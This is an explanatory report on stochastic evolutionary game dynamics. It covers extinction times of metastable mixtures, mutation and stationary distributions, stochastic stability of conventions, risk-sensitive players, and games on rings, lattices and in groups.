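Park and Traulsen (2017), in *Extinction dynamics from meta-stable coexistences in an evolutionary game*, applied the method to a model with no exact formula. The population can grow and shrink, with its typical size set by a parameter M, and payoffs determine who dies when two individuals compete. The state has two dimensions, one for each type's abundance, so they had to find the path to extinction numerically. In one example, type X is more than three times as common as type Y. The exponents are 0.032M for the loss of X and 0.006M for the loss of Y, so Y almost always disappears first. In 10,000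 simulated runs with M = 400, the average path closely followed the calculated one.

With other payoffs, the more common type was more likely to disappear first. The distance from the mixture to each extinction point predicted which type would disappear first better than abundance did, but it also failed for some payoffs. Only the exponent along the whole path predicted this correctly in every case.

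### Where the diffusion approximation fails

Zhou and Qian found that the diffusion approximation is inaccurate for long climbs. The error comes from the slope it assigns to the landscape. If r is the ratio of upward to downward steps, the true slope has size log r, while the diffusion uses 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which never exceeds 2 however strong selection is. For r = 2, these are 0.69 and 0.67. For r = 148, the ratio for a lone cooperator at β = 5 in a large population, they are 5 and 1.97.

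These errors add up over the whole climb. In the running game with N = 100 and β = 1, the true exponent is 25 and the diffusion approximation gives 24.0, so it underestimates the lifetime by a factor of about 2.7. At β = 5 the exponents are 125 and 72.5, and the factor is about 6 × 10²².

Many authors simplify the diffusion further by holding the noise constant and making the pull towards equilibrium linear. Under pairwise comparison, this linear version gives exactly the right exponent. Assaf and Mobilia regard the agreement as a coincidence with no general implications, and results for the Moran process support their view. With fitness equal to payoff, the linear version puts both edges 0.1N above the valley floor, but the true heights are 0.141N for the loss of cooperators and 0.080N for the loss of defectors. It therefore misses that defectors are much more likely to disappear first.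 The full diffusion gives 0.139N and 0.079N, close to the true heights, because selection is mild.

Assaf and Mobilia worked out how weak selection has to be for diffusion approximations of the Moran process to be accurate. The error in the exponent grows like Nw³ for the full diffusion and Nw² for the linear version, so the selection strength w must be far below N^(−1/3) for the full diffusion and N^(−1/2) for the linear version. In a population of 1,000, these limits are 0.1 and 0.03. Mobilia and Assaf also tested the linear version on fixation probabilities in a coordination game with 100 individuals. Its error was at most about 7% at w = 0.1, but exponentially large at w = 0.75.

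### Hawks, doves and coin-tossers

Nunn and colleagues calculated how likely each outcome is when coin-tossers compete with pure hawks and pure doves in a population of K animals. They set the cost of injury to twice the value of the resource, so that coin-tossing is the mixed equilibrium strategy. Two random animals meet and one replaces the other, with the higher-payoff type slightly more likely to be the one that replaces.

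Selection soon makes hawks and doves equally common, and all three types then earn the same payoff. Under the replicator equation, the population would stay there, with any number of coin-tossers. In a finite population, chance moves the population through these balanced states until either the coin-tossers or the pure types are gone.

Coin-tossers benefit from fluctuations in the share of hawkish acts. When that share deviates from one half by δ, they earn Cδ²/2 more than the average animal, where C is the cost of injury. The average of δ² is proportional to 1/K, so doubling the population halves their average advantage. It also halves the strength of random drift. The ratio of the two therefore stays the same, so the probability of each outcome stops depending on K in large populations.

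Let y be the share of doves, equal to that of hawks, once the population is balanced. Nunn and colleagues' formula for the probability that coin-tossers take over is

1 − G(y)/G(1/2), with G(y) = 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y).

When the three types start in equal numbers, this formula gives 51%, compared with 33% if coin-tossers had no advantage. It reportedly agrees with simulations of 2,000 animals. A direct calculation from the same model gives a simpler formula, 1 − 4y², which yields 56% from equal numbers. The calculation tracks the ratio of √(hawks × doves) to coin-tossers, which only chance, not selection, can change. The two formulas differ by at most about five percentage points, and neither contains K.

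A single coin-tosser among hawks and doves takes over with a probability proportional to 1/K. A few hawks and doves among coin-tossers are much less likely to displace them. But when the coin-tossers do disappear, which takes a time proportional to K, the remaining hawks and doves coexist for a time that grows exponentially with K. With 2,000 animals, the exponent is about 125.

### When a temporary mixture counts as coexistence

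Antal and Scheuring wrote that in large populations the two strategies "remain practically" in coexistence. That description is fair if the mixture lasts longer than the period of interest and much longer than selection takes to restore it; without the second condition, there is no settled mixture. If a generation lasts an hour, the mixture in the running example at β = 1 lasts 11 days with 20 individuals, 27 years with 50 and 4.9 million years with 100. Over a year of observation, the mixture is temporary with 20 individuals and effectively stable with 50 or 100.

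The longest of these lifetimes depend on payoffs and population size staying constant and on mutation never restoring a lost strategy. These assumptions are hardly plausible over millions of years, so the lifetimes are not forecasts. A change in conditions would probably end such a mixture long before chance did.

*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* defines a mixture as metastable if the fixation probability has a plateau around it whose height stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the population grows. This definition does not involve time. If selection weakens slowly with population size, as the paper assumes, a two-player snowdrift game has a metastable mixture only if x* is one half. In this model, a metastable hawk-dove mixture at any other frequency requires interactions among more than two players, possibly many more.

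By this definition, the mixture at 45% cooperators is not metastable, because in very large populations it almost always ends with the loss of the cooperators. Yet with N = 100 and β = 1 it lasts for hundreds of billions of steps. The definition depends on whether the eventual winner is uncertain, not on how long the mixture lasts. An ecologist who wants to know whether both types will still be present next year needs to know the mixture's lifetime.

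Both strategies can also persist while their shares keep changing. Denisov and colleagues simulated two populations, males and females, in which one sex gains whatever the other loses. At the replicator equation's equilibrium, half of each sex uses each strategy, and the quasi-stationary averages match this at every population size. But with 100 or 200 players of each sex, the quasi-stationary distribution dips at that point. The populations circle around the equilibrium, so they spend little time at their average shares.

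## What happens when mutations keep arriving

Without mutation, a population that loses its last stag hunter hunts hare forever. Most real populations have some source of new variants, because genes mutate, migrants arrive and people experiment or make mistakes. A population can then leave any state, including the uniform ones, so fixation is not permanent. Its long-run behavior is described by its stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each state.

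In pairwise comparison with mutation, the focal individual switches to the other strategy with probability μ in each step, regardless of payoffs. Otherwise it compares its payoff with a role model's, as before.

### Two states and a rare mutant

Suppose mutants are so rare that each one's line dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. The population is then uniform almost all the time, and only two states matter. An all-defector population turns into an all-cooperator one if a cooperator appears and its line takes over, which has probability μφ_A per step. The reverse change has probability μφ_B. Here φ_A and φ_B are the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. Over a long period, the population makes equally many changes in each direction:

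(share of time all defect) × μφ_A = (share of time all cooperate) × μφ_B.

The two shares add up to 1, so

share of time all cooperate = φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B).

The mutation rate cancels. It determines how often the population switches, but not how it divides its time.

In the running stag-hunt example under pairwise comparison, φ_B is e^(2β) times φ_A, so everyone hunts stag for a fraction 1/(1 + e^(2β)) of the time. At β = 1 this fraction is 12% for any population size. With N = 20 and one mutation per 1,000 steps, the formula implies that an all-hare population lasts 2.6 million steps on average and an all-stag population about 350,000.

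*Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) derived these shares for the Moran process. With fitness equal to payoff, the stag hunters' share is 11% at N = 20 but only about 0.1% at N = 100, because the hare hunter's relative advantage in fixation grows with N under that process. The paper also allows the two directions of mutation to have different rates, which multiply φ_A and φ_B. Under pairwise comparison at β = 1, the population would spend equal time in each convention if hare hunters mutated 7.4 times as often as stag hunters.

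### Why the snowdrift game needs far rarer mutants

In the running snowdrift example, the two-state formula gives the wrong answer for most mutation rates, because a mutant often starts a long-lasting mixture and the next mutant arrives before the mixture ends. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is also e^(2β) in this game, so the formula again gives 12% for all-cooperation at β = 1.

With 20 individuals, β = 1 and one mutation per 1,000 steps, a stag-hunt population is mixed about 4% of the time and a snowdrift population about 75%. The table's middle columns give the average number of steps from a mutant's appearance in a uniform population until the population is uniform again. The last two columns give the highest mutation rate at which the population is mixed at most 5% of the time.

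| N (β = 1) | Mixed steps per mutant, stag hunt | Mixed steps per mutant, snowdrift | Highest rate, stag hunt | Highest rate, snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | 2,800 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 50 | 88 | 7.2 million | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 140 million |
| 100 | 173 | 2.6 trillion | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 50 trillion |

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, proved general bounds of this kind. They measured the error of the two-state formula by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a permitted error ε, their results are:

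- In games without stable coexistence, including the stag hunt, the error stays below ε if μ is less than ε divided by a quantity of order N ln N.
- In coexistence games, the error can stay below ε only if μ is less than ε divided by a quantity of order √N × e^N.

The first condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. In the stag hunt used as the running example, the time per mutant grows only in proportion to N, because selection soon eliminates most mutant lines. The N ln N term covers slower cases, such as neutral mutants.

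The e^N in the second condition is shorthand, since Wu and colleagues set β to 1 and treated the payoffs as numbers of order one. For the running snowdrift game, their full expression contains the factor e^(βN/4), which also governs the lifetime of the mixture. With N = 100 and β = 1, this factor is e²⁵ rather than e¹⁰⁰, so the shorthand is right that the growth is exponential in N but does not give a usable threshold. They also note that if β shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the contrast between games disappears and the N ln N rule applies to all of them.

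A mutation rate of 1 in 50 trillion steps is hardly realistic for a population of 100. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, therefore warn that fixation probabilities may not be the most relevant measure for traits that can coexist. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the snowdrift population in the running example stays close to an even mixture, with about 51% defectors on average, whereas the two-state formula predicts 88%.

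### The more common strategy at any mutation rate

Although the two-state formula badly overestimates the defectors' majority in the snowdrift game, it correctly identifies defection as the more common strategy. Antal and colleagues proved that this agreement is general for pairwise comparison. The inequality that decides which lone mutant has the better chance of taking over also decides which strategy is more common on average, at any mutation rate and any selection intensity:

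a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

The proof starts from payoffs for which the two sides are equal, so selection is symmetric between the two strategies. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the stationary distribution is also symmetric, and each strategy makes up half the population on average. Raising a or b then makes cooperators more likely to spread in the mixed states where that payoff matters, so their average share rises above one half, while raising c or d lowers it below one half.

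In both running games a + b = c + d and a > d, so the inequality fails and defectors are more common at every population size. Antal and colleagues give an example of a snowdrift game, with payoffs R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1, in which the more common strategy depends on N. Defectors are more common when N is below 18, cooperators are more common when N is above 18, and the two are equally common when N is 18.

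The inequality does not determine the size of the majority. In the running stag hunt example with N = 20 and β = 1, hare hunters average about 88% of the population if mutation is rare and close to 50% if most changes of strategy are mutations. The inequality applies to the Moran process with linear fitness only under weak selection. McAvoy and Wakeley found that in populations with spatial structure, the mutation rate can even affect which trait selection favours.

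More frequent mutation also changes the mix of strategies in a stag-hunt population between switches. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* reports two metastable mixtures, one near each uniform state, in coordination games such as the one between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The mixtures move towards each other as mutation increases. If the two strategies earn the same against an evenly split population, the mixtures merge smoothly into one. Otherwise, one disappears abruptly.

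In the running stag hunt, for a large population under pairwise comparison, selection increases a small deviation from an even split at a rate proportional to (1 − μ)β/4, and mutation reduces it at a rate proportional to 2μ. When mutation is the stronger force, the even mixture becomes stable and the two conventions merge into it. At β = 1, this happens once μ exceeds 1/9.

### How long the long run takes to arrive

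A stationary distribution is informative only if the population has had time to approach it. *Mixing Times in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) measures this delay by the mixing time, the number of steps until the total variation distance from the stationary distribution falls to a small threshold, usually 1/4.

The study examined one symmetric coordination game and one symmetric coexistence game in a population of 100. The mutation rate was 1/101, at which every number of mutants would be equally likely without selection. Stronger selection increased the mixing time in the coordination game and reduced it in the coexistence game. Without mutation, stronger selection has the opposite effect on fixation times in both games.

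The example games with 20 individuals follow the same pattern. In the table, β = 1 where there is selection. The first row is for a population that starts evenly split and has no mutation. The second is for a population that starts with only cooperators and has one mutation per 1,000 steps. The values in the second row are approximate.

| Average steps (first row) or mixing time (second row) | No selection | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
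|---|---|---|---|
| From an even split to uniformity | 535 | 197 | 5,200 |
| From all-cooperation to within 1/4 of the stationary distribution | 7,000 | Over 300,000 | 2,000 |

In the stag hunt, selection quickly carries a mixed population to one end, where everyone plays the same strategy. It approaches the stationary distribution slowly, though, because it must have had a realistic chance to visit the other end, and selection opposes that crossing. In the snowdrift game, the stationary distribution lies mostly around a mixture of the two strategies. Selection carries the population to that mixture and holds it there, so the population approaches the stationary distribution quickly but takes a long time to become uniform.

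For the symmetric coordination game, Black and colleagues derived a formula for this. A population that starts near one end soon settles into a distribution around it, and probability then shifts slowly to the other side. After t steps the remaining distance is e^(−Et)/2, where E is the sum of the switching rates in the two directions. It reaches 1/4 at t = (ln 2)/E. They calculated E with the WKB method and found that it shrinks exponentially with N. Numerical solutions agreed well with the formula except in small populations, where treating the share of mutants as a continuous variable is inaccurate.

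### Counting mistakes

Economists reached the same question by asking which of several conventions a society will follow in the long run. In models published in 1993 by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately by Peyton Young, players usually choose the best reply to what others are doing or copy whoever earns most, but occasionally they make a mistake. Apart from the mistakes, these dynamics are essentially deterministic, so a population that follows a convention returns to it after a few deviations. It changes convention only if enough mistakes happen close together to carry it past the interior equilibrium.

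The conventions can then be compared by counting the mistakes needed to upset each one. With Skyrms's payoffs, a stag hunter earns 4 with another stag hunter and nothing alone, a hare hunter always earns 3, and the interior equilibrium is at three quarters stag hunters. In a population of 100, it takes 25 simultaneous mistakes to make hare hunting the better choice when everyone hunts stag, and 76 to make stag hunting better when everyone hunts hare. If each player makes a mistake with probability ε, the first event has a probability of order ε²⁵ and the second of order ε⁷⁶. As ε approaches zero, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, and the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

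A state is stochastically stable if its share of the stationary distribution stays above zero as the noise vanishes. In a large population, the convention that takes more mistakes to leave is the one with the larger range of starting points, which is the risk-dominant one. In the running stag hunt, the two conventions would tie if not for the defectors' additional partner. With 20 individuals, it takes ten mistakes to leave the stag convention and twelve to leave the hare convention. Because of this small difference, the population spends all its time hunting hare in the limit, whereas under pairwise comparison at β = 1 it spends 12% of its time hunting stag.

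### The wait, and a reply from neighbourhoods

Counting mistakes identifies the eventual convention but not how long players take to reach it. Ellison and colleagues (2016) object that if players intend to choose best replies but err with a constant probability, the expected time to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium grows exponentially with population size.

Even with a high error rate, mistakes rarely move the population from stag to hare, which is the easier of the two changes. Suppose all 100 players in Skyrms's game revise their choice in every period and each errs with probability 5%. The change then needs at least 25 mistakes in the same period, which happens about once in 55 billion periods. With 200 players it needs at least 50, which happens about once in 5 × 10²⁰ periods.

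The objection also applies to the fully stochastic processes of the earlier sections. In those processes, a single mutant can change the convention, but its chance of doing so also shrinks exponentially. With N = 100, β = 1 and one mutation per 1,000 steps, the stag hunt used as the running example takes trillions of generations to move from stag to hare.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared populations in which everyone meets everyone with populations in which players meet only a few neighbours. He concluded that history largely determines what people do over any realistic period in a large population where everyone meets everyone, but that the forces favouring the risk-dominant convention can plausibly decide the outcome where players meet only a few neighbours.

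To illustrate the mechanism, suppose players are arranged in a ring. Each plays Skyrms's game with their two neighbours and chooses the best reply to what those neighbours did last time. Everyone hunts stag until two adjacent players switch to hare by mistake. Each of them now has one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag. Hunting stag would earn them an average of 2, so they stay with hare, which earns 3. The stag hunters on either side of the pair face the same comparison and switch too. Hare hunting then spreads by one player in each direction per period until it covers the ring.

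Two adjacent mistakes are therefore enough to turn an all-stag ring to hare, however large the ring is, and a larger ring gives them more places to occur. With 100 players and a 5% error rate, such a pair appears about once every four periods. A group of stag hunters in an all-hare ring does not spread, because the players at its edges do better by switching back to hare.

Ellison's argument depends on one convention being clearly risk-dominant. In the running stag hunt, a player with one neighbour of each kind expects 2.5 from either choice, so neither convention has an advantage in spreading. The argument also assumes that players choose best replies. If they instead inherit their behaviour and stay close to their parents, neighbours are often relatives. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, found that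 this can favour the payoff-dominant strategy even when it is not risk-dominant.

### Which noise vanishes first

Fudenberg and colleagues found that when mutations are rare, a large population spends almost all its time playing the strategy with the higher geometric mean payoff, which need not be the risk-dominant one. Selection in their Moran process is itself random, so the number of mutations needed to cross the interior equilibrium does not by itself determine which strategy prevails.

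One of their examples is a coordination game in which A earns 16 against A and 8 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 24 against B. Strategy B is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Averaged over all possible compositions of the population, B earns 12.5 and A earns 12. But B's payoff varies much more, and its geometric mean is 10.1, compared with 11.8 for A. The Moran process therefore selects A, and as N grows, the ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B increases by about 16% with each additional individual.

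The same approach applies to three competing languages, where payoffs measure how well people communicate. Two speakers of the same language earn 10 each if it is the first language, 9 if it is the second and 8 if it is the third. Speakers of different languages earn 1 each. The process selects the first language. If speakers of the third language earn 2.5 instead of 1 when they talk to speakers of the other languages, the process selects the third, although everyone would communicate better in the first. Under the replicator equation, the first language would still win from slightly more starting points than the third.

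For a given game and update rule, the prediction can depend on whether mutation becomes rare before or after the population becomes large. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss this for hawk-dove games. If μ approaches zero first, the population spends almost all its time in uniform states at every N, and increasing N only determines which one prevails. If N grows first while μ stays fixed, earlier results suggest that the stationary distribution concentrates near the mixture. Given the thresholds in the table above, the second case is usually the relevant one for a real snowdrift population.

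In the stag hunt, the order of the limits also determines how much the starting point matters. If N is fixed and enough time passes, the population settles into a stationary distribution that doesn't depend on where it started. If N grows while the period of observation stays fixed, the population follows the replicator equation closely and remains at whichever convention it reaches first. The randomness of imitation also adds noise. In the running example, the time spent hunting stag approaches zero if β grows without limit, but stays at 12% if β remains 1 and only the mutation rate goes to zero.

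### Players who like or dislike risk

Risk dominance assumes that players care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, dropped this assumption. Their players value an uncertain payoff X at

(1/θ) × log(average of e^(θX)).

If θ is positive, high payoffs count for more and the player is risk-seeking. If θ is negative, low payoffs count for more and the player is risk-averse. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

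In the running stag hunt, this changes the share of stag hunters at which both choices are equally attractive from one half to

x* = 1/(1 + e^(2θ)).

At θ = 0.5 the threshold is 27%, and at θ = −0.5 it is 73%. Risk-seeking players therefore need far fewer mistakes to leave the hare convention. In a large population, any positive θ makes stag hunting stochastically stable. Any negative θ selects hare hunting, whose lowest payoff is 2, compared with 1 for stag hunting.

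In Skyrms's version, hare hunting has a larger advantage, so a slight taste for risk does not change which convention is selected. The change occurs at θ of about 0.61, where players value an even chance of 0 or 4 as highly as a certain 3.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that the effect has the same direction whether all mistakes are equally likely or, as under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Risk attitudes make no difference only if one convention has both the higher payoff when everyone follows it and the better worst case. No stag hunt meets this condition, because stag hunting has the higher payoff when everyone does it and hare hunting has the better worst case. In a large population of such players, sufficiently strong risk-seeking therefore selects stag hunting in every stag hunt, and sufficiently strong risk aversion selects hare hunting.

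The Moran process with fitness equal to payoff also penalises variable payoffs, even though its members don't make choices or weigh risks. The penalty applies to variation in a strategy's average payoff as the composition of the population changes, not to uncertainty about a single partner.

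## Networks and larger groups

In Ellison's ring, a convention spread because players met only their neighbours. The same restriction changes a lone mutant's chance of taking over and how long that takes, because its descendants or imitators stay next to each other.

### A cluster on a ring

Suppose N individuals stand in a ring, and each earns the average payoff π from its two neighbours. In the birth-death Moran process with exponential fitness e^(βπ), each offspring replaces one of its parent's neighbours. A lone mutant's lineage therefore forms one unbroken cluster, which can grow or shrink only at its edges.

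A cooperator and a defector face each other at each end of the cluster. As long as there are at least two individuals of each type, both have one neighbour of each type. The cooperator earns (R + S)/2 and the defector (T + P)/2, however large the cluster is. Comparing these two payoffs defines risk dominance. In both running games, each payoff is 2.5, so the cluster is as likely to grow as to shrink.

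Selection acts only when one individual of a type is left. In the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter earns 1 and its neighbours 2.5, while the last hare hunter earns 3 and its neighbours 2.5. The landscape therefore rises to q_1 = e^(1.5β), stays level until q_(N−2), and ends at q_(N−1) = e^(2β). The lone stag hunter takes over with probability

φ_1 = 1/[1 + (N − 2)e^(1.5β) + e^(2β)].

For a lone snowdrift cooperator, 0.5 replaces 1.5 in this formula. Pairwise comparison between neighbours gives the same probabilities. The table compares the ring with a well-mixed population, in which everyone meets everyone else.

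| Lone mutant (β = 1) | Ring, N = 20 | Well mixed, N = 20 | Ring, N = 100 | Well mixed, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | 1.1% | 0.039% | 0.22% | 1 in 2.7 trillion |
| Hare hunter | 8.3% | 0.29% | 1.7% | 1 in 370 billion |
| Snowdrift cooperator | 2.6% | 7.2% | 0.59% | 7.5% |
| Snowdrift defector | 19% | 53% | 4.3% | 55% |

On a ring, a single stag hunter's chance of fixation falls like 1/N instead of exponentially, and selection no longer maintains the snowdrift mixture. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, a ring of 100 players that starts with one block of 50 snowdrift cooperators becomes uniform after about 260,000 steps, compared with 4.3 trillion in a well-mixed population.

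A cluster playing the risk-dominant strategy tends to grow once it has at least two members. Raising R in the stag hunt from 4 to 5 gives a lone stag hunter an 8% chance of taking over a ring of any size. In a well-mixed population of 100, its chance would be less than one in a million.

### Birth first or death first

In the death-birth version, a randomly chosen individual dies, and its two neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. In a well-mixed population, the order of birth and death makes no difference if offspring can replace their own parents. On a ring, the order changes who competes with whom. An edge cooperator now competes with the defector two places away, which does not benefit from its cooperation, rather than with the adjacent defector, which does.

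In the running snowdrift game, when an edge defector dies, the neighboring cooperator earns 2.5 and the competing defector earns 1. When an edge cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it earns 3 and the competing defector earns 2.5. Cooperators are more likely to fill the empty site in both cases, so a lone cooperator has a 41% chance of taking over a large ring at β = 1.

Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2018), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, calculated takeover times as β grows without limit. They excluded ties such as R + S = T + P, so their results apply to this report's example games only if the payoffs are changed. Raising T in the snowdrift game from 4 to 6 is enough for a lone defector to take over under both rules.

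With birth first, the individual with the highest payoff always reproduces. The lone defector earns 6 from each neighbour, so its first offspring always replaces a cooperator. After that, the defectors at the edges of the cluster earn the most, an average of 3.5 compared with at most 3 for any cooperator. On average, half of their offspring replace a cooperator and half replace another defector, so the cluster never shrinks. The takeover needs one step for the first replacement and an average of two for each of the remaining N − 2.

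When death comes before reproduction, a lone defector has a 1/3 probability of dying before it spreads. A cluster of two defectors cannot shrink, but larger clusters can, because defectors inside the cluster earn only 1. When a defector at the edge dies, the neighbouring cooperator fills its place, and when a cooperator at the edge dies, a defector does. These deaths are equally likely, so the cluster's size changes at random even though selection determines who fills each empty place.

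| Lone defector, T = 6, very strong selection | Birth-death | Death-birth | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking over | 100% | 67% | 1/N |
| Steps to take over | 2N − 3 | N[3N(N − 1) − 2]/12 | N(N² − 1)/6 |
| Steps, N = 10 | 17 | 223 | 165 |
| Steps, N = 100 | 197 | 247,483 | 166,650 |

In a well-mixed population, this game has a mixed state with 25% cooperators. The lifetime of that state contains the factor e^(βN/8), so it grows without limit as the selection strength β increases. On the ring, takeover takes about 2N steps if birth comes before death in each step, and about N³/4 if death comes first. Altrock and colleagues simulated a snowdrift game with ten individuals and β = 10, and found that the standard deviation of the takeover time was 4 steps with birth first and 169 with death first.

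The fast takeover requires T + P > 2R, which holds in neither interpretation of the game. With shared shovelling, the cost would have to exceed the benefit, and in hawk-dove, the resource would have to be worth more than the injury costs. Cooperators cannot take over quickly with birth first either. Once a cooperator has two cooperating neighbours, it has the highest payoff and its offspring replace only other cooperators, so very strong selection freezes the mixture.

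With death first, by contrast, a lone shoveller can take over if R + S > T + P, which holds when shovelling costs less than two thirds of the benefit. The formulas then give a 67% chance of takeover and a time of about N²/2 steps. The running example, with benefit 3 and cost 2, lies exactly on this boundary.

### Cooperators on a lattice

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli placed the snowdrift game on two-dimensional lattices in 2004. According to EvoLudo, when a site is updated under their rule, its occupant competes with all its neighbours. A neighbour can take over the site only if it has a higher payoff, and the probability that it does so is proportional to the difference in payoff. In a well-mixed population this rule leads to the replicator equation, so any difference between the lattice and well-mixed outcomes comes from the lattice.

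Lattices were known to help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, where compact clusters reduce their contact with defectors. In the snowdrift game on lattices, however, Hauert and Doebeli found fewer cooperators than the replicator equation predicts over much of the range of costs, and at high costs cooperators died out. They saw this on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether all sites changed at once or one at a time.

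The running payoffs show one reason. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator and a rare defector each earn 1 more than the residents, but these payoff differences change on a square lattice with four neighbours per site.

| Lone individual | Its payoff | Each neighbour's payoff | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among defectors | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Defector among cooperators | 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

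Local interaction removes most of the advantage of rare cooperators, because a lone cooperator raises the payoffs of the very defectors it competes with. It also adds to the advantage of rare defectors, since a lone defector lowers its competitors' payoffs.

Defectors also invade larger clusters of cooperators. At a straight front, an edge cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.75, while the defector opposite earns 1.75, so cooperators advance. But they advance unevenly, which leaves some defectors with three cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 3.25. These defectors then spread into the cluster. In EvoLudo simulations, cooperators survive as thin branches and isolated individuals instead of compact blocks.

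Hauert and Doebeli did not claim that spatial structure always reduces cooperation. McLoone, Fan and colleagues (2018) report in *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model* that the lattice raised cooperation where x* was small. This result is hard to reconcile with EvoLudo, where cooperators die out at the high costs that make x* small.

Later work suggests that the result depends more on the details. EvoLudo reports that if individuals can cooperate with any probability, a lattice lowers the average probability from about 30% to 10% when all sites change at once, but raises it when they change one at a time.

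The update rule can reverse the effect altogether. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, studied large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, z. They assumed death-birth updating and weak selection, and used an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. Their equation moves the interior equilibrium of the running games from one half to

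stag hunt: 1/2 − z/[(z − 2)(z + 1)],

snowdrift: 1/2 + z/[(z − 2)(z + 1)].

| Neighbours | Stag hunters needed | Snowdrift cooperators at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None: always favoured | All |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 7 | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

With four neighbours, the predicted share of snowdrift cooperators is therefore 90%, although under Hauert and Doebeli's rule it is often below the well-mixed value. As on the ring, the difference depends on whether a cooperator competes with the neighbours it helps or with individuals two steps away.

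Stag hunters gain too. Pi and colleagues also derived the condition under which a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In the running stag-hunt example, the condition holds when each player has up to seven neighbours but not when each has eight, in line with the one-third law.

In the same paper, the game between two neighbours can change over time, independently of their behaviour, so only the average payoffs matter. With eight neighbours, playing the snowdrift game from the running example 6% of the time and the stag hunt the rest is enough for selection to favour a lone cooperator.

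Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, also let the players' choices determine which game comes next. Such changes helped cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game. Their condition for selection to favour cooperation applies to any network, including a star, where one hub connects all the others. On a star, selection does not favour cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, however large the benefit. If the players sometimes play a snowdrift game instead, selection favours cooperation when the benefit is large enough.

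### Three in a boat

Many joint tasks involve more than two individuals. Lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia, hunt by driving prey towards others that lie in wait. This fails with two lionesses, can work with three and works better with four. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, modelled such tasks with a threshold number of contributors. Players in their model choose only whether to contribute, unlike those in Molina and Earn's.

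Groups of n form at random. Each cooperator pays a cost c. If at least M members cooperate, the total contribution is multiplied by F and divided equally among all n. With k cooperators in the group, the payoffs are

defector: kFc/n if k ≥ M, otherwise 0,

cooperator: the same amount minus c.

In a simple case, a boat with three people moves only if at least two row, so n = 3 and M = 2, with F = 2.4 and c = 1.

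| Others who row | Payoff from rowing | Payoff from sitting | Gain from rowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

The choice resembles a stag hunt when few people row, because one rower is useless without another. It resembles a snowdrift game when many do, because a third rower gains less than the effort costs. In an infinite population with a share x of rowers, the average gain is

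−(1 − x)² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x) − 0.2x² = −1 + 3.2x − 2.4x².

This is zero at x = 1/2 and x = 5/6 and positive between them. Rowing disappears if fewer than half the population row at the start, but if more than half do, the population settles at five sixths rowers. The population therefore has both the barrier of a coordination game and the stable mixture of a coexistence game.

For other groups, let H(x) be the probability that at least M of a player's n − 1 partners cooperate, plus M times the probability that exactly M − 1 do. The second term counts the occasions when the player's own contribution makes the difference. The average gain from cooperating is c[(F/n)H(x) − 1]. In the supplement to their paper, Pacheco and colleagues prove that, for thresholds between 1 and n, H rises from 0 to a peak at x = M/n and then falls to 1. This leaves three main cases:

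- If F/n is below 1/H(M/n), defectors always earn more.
- If F/n is between 1/H(M/n) and 1, there is a barrier below M/n and a stable mixture above it.
- If F/n is above 1, only the barrier remains, and cooperation takes over beyond it.

In the boat, H peaks at 4/3, so both equilibria exist when F is between 2.25 and 3.

### When the population is not much larger than the group

A defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator does, and this difference matters more when groups make up a large part of the population. If the whole population forms one group, everyone receives the same share of the benefit but only cooperators contribute, so defectors always have a higher payoff.

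For the boat, drawing groups without replacement from a population of N with i rowers makes the rowers' advantage proportional to

−2.4i² + (3.2N − 2.4)i − N² − 0.2N + 2.8.

| Population | Numbers of rowers at which rowing pays more |
|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | None |
| 50 | 28 to 38 |
| 100 | 52 to 80 |
| 1,000 | 502 to 830 |

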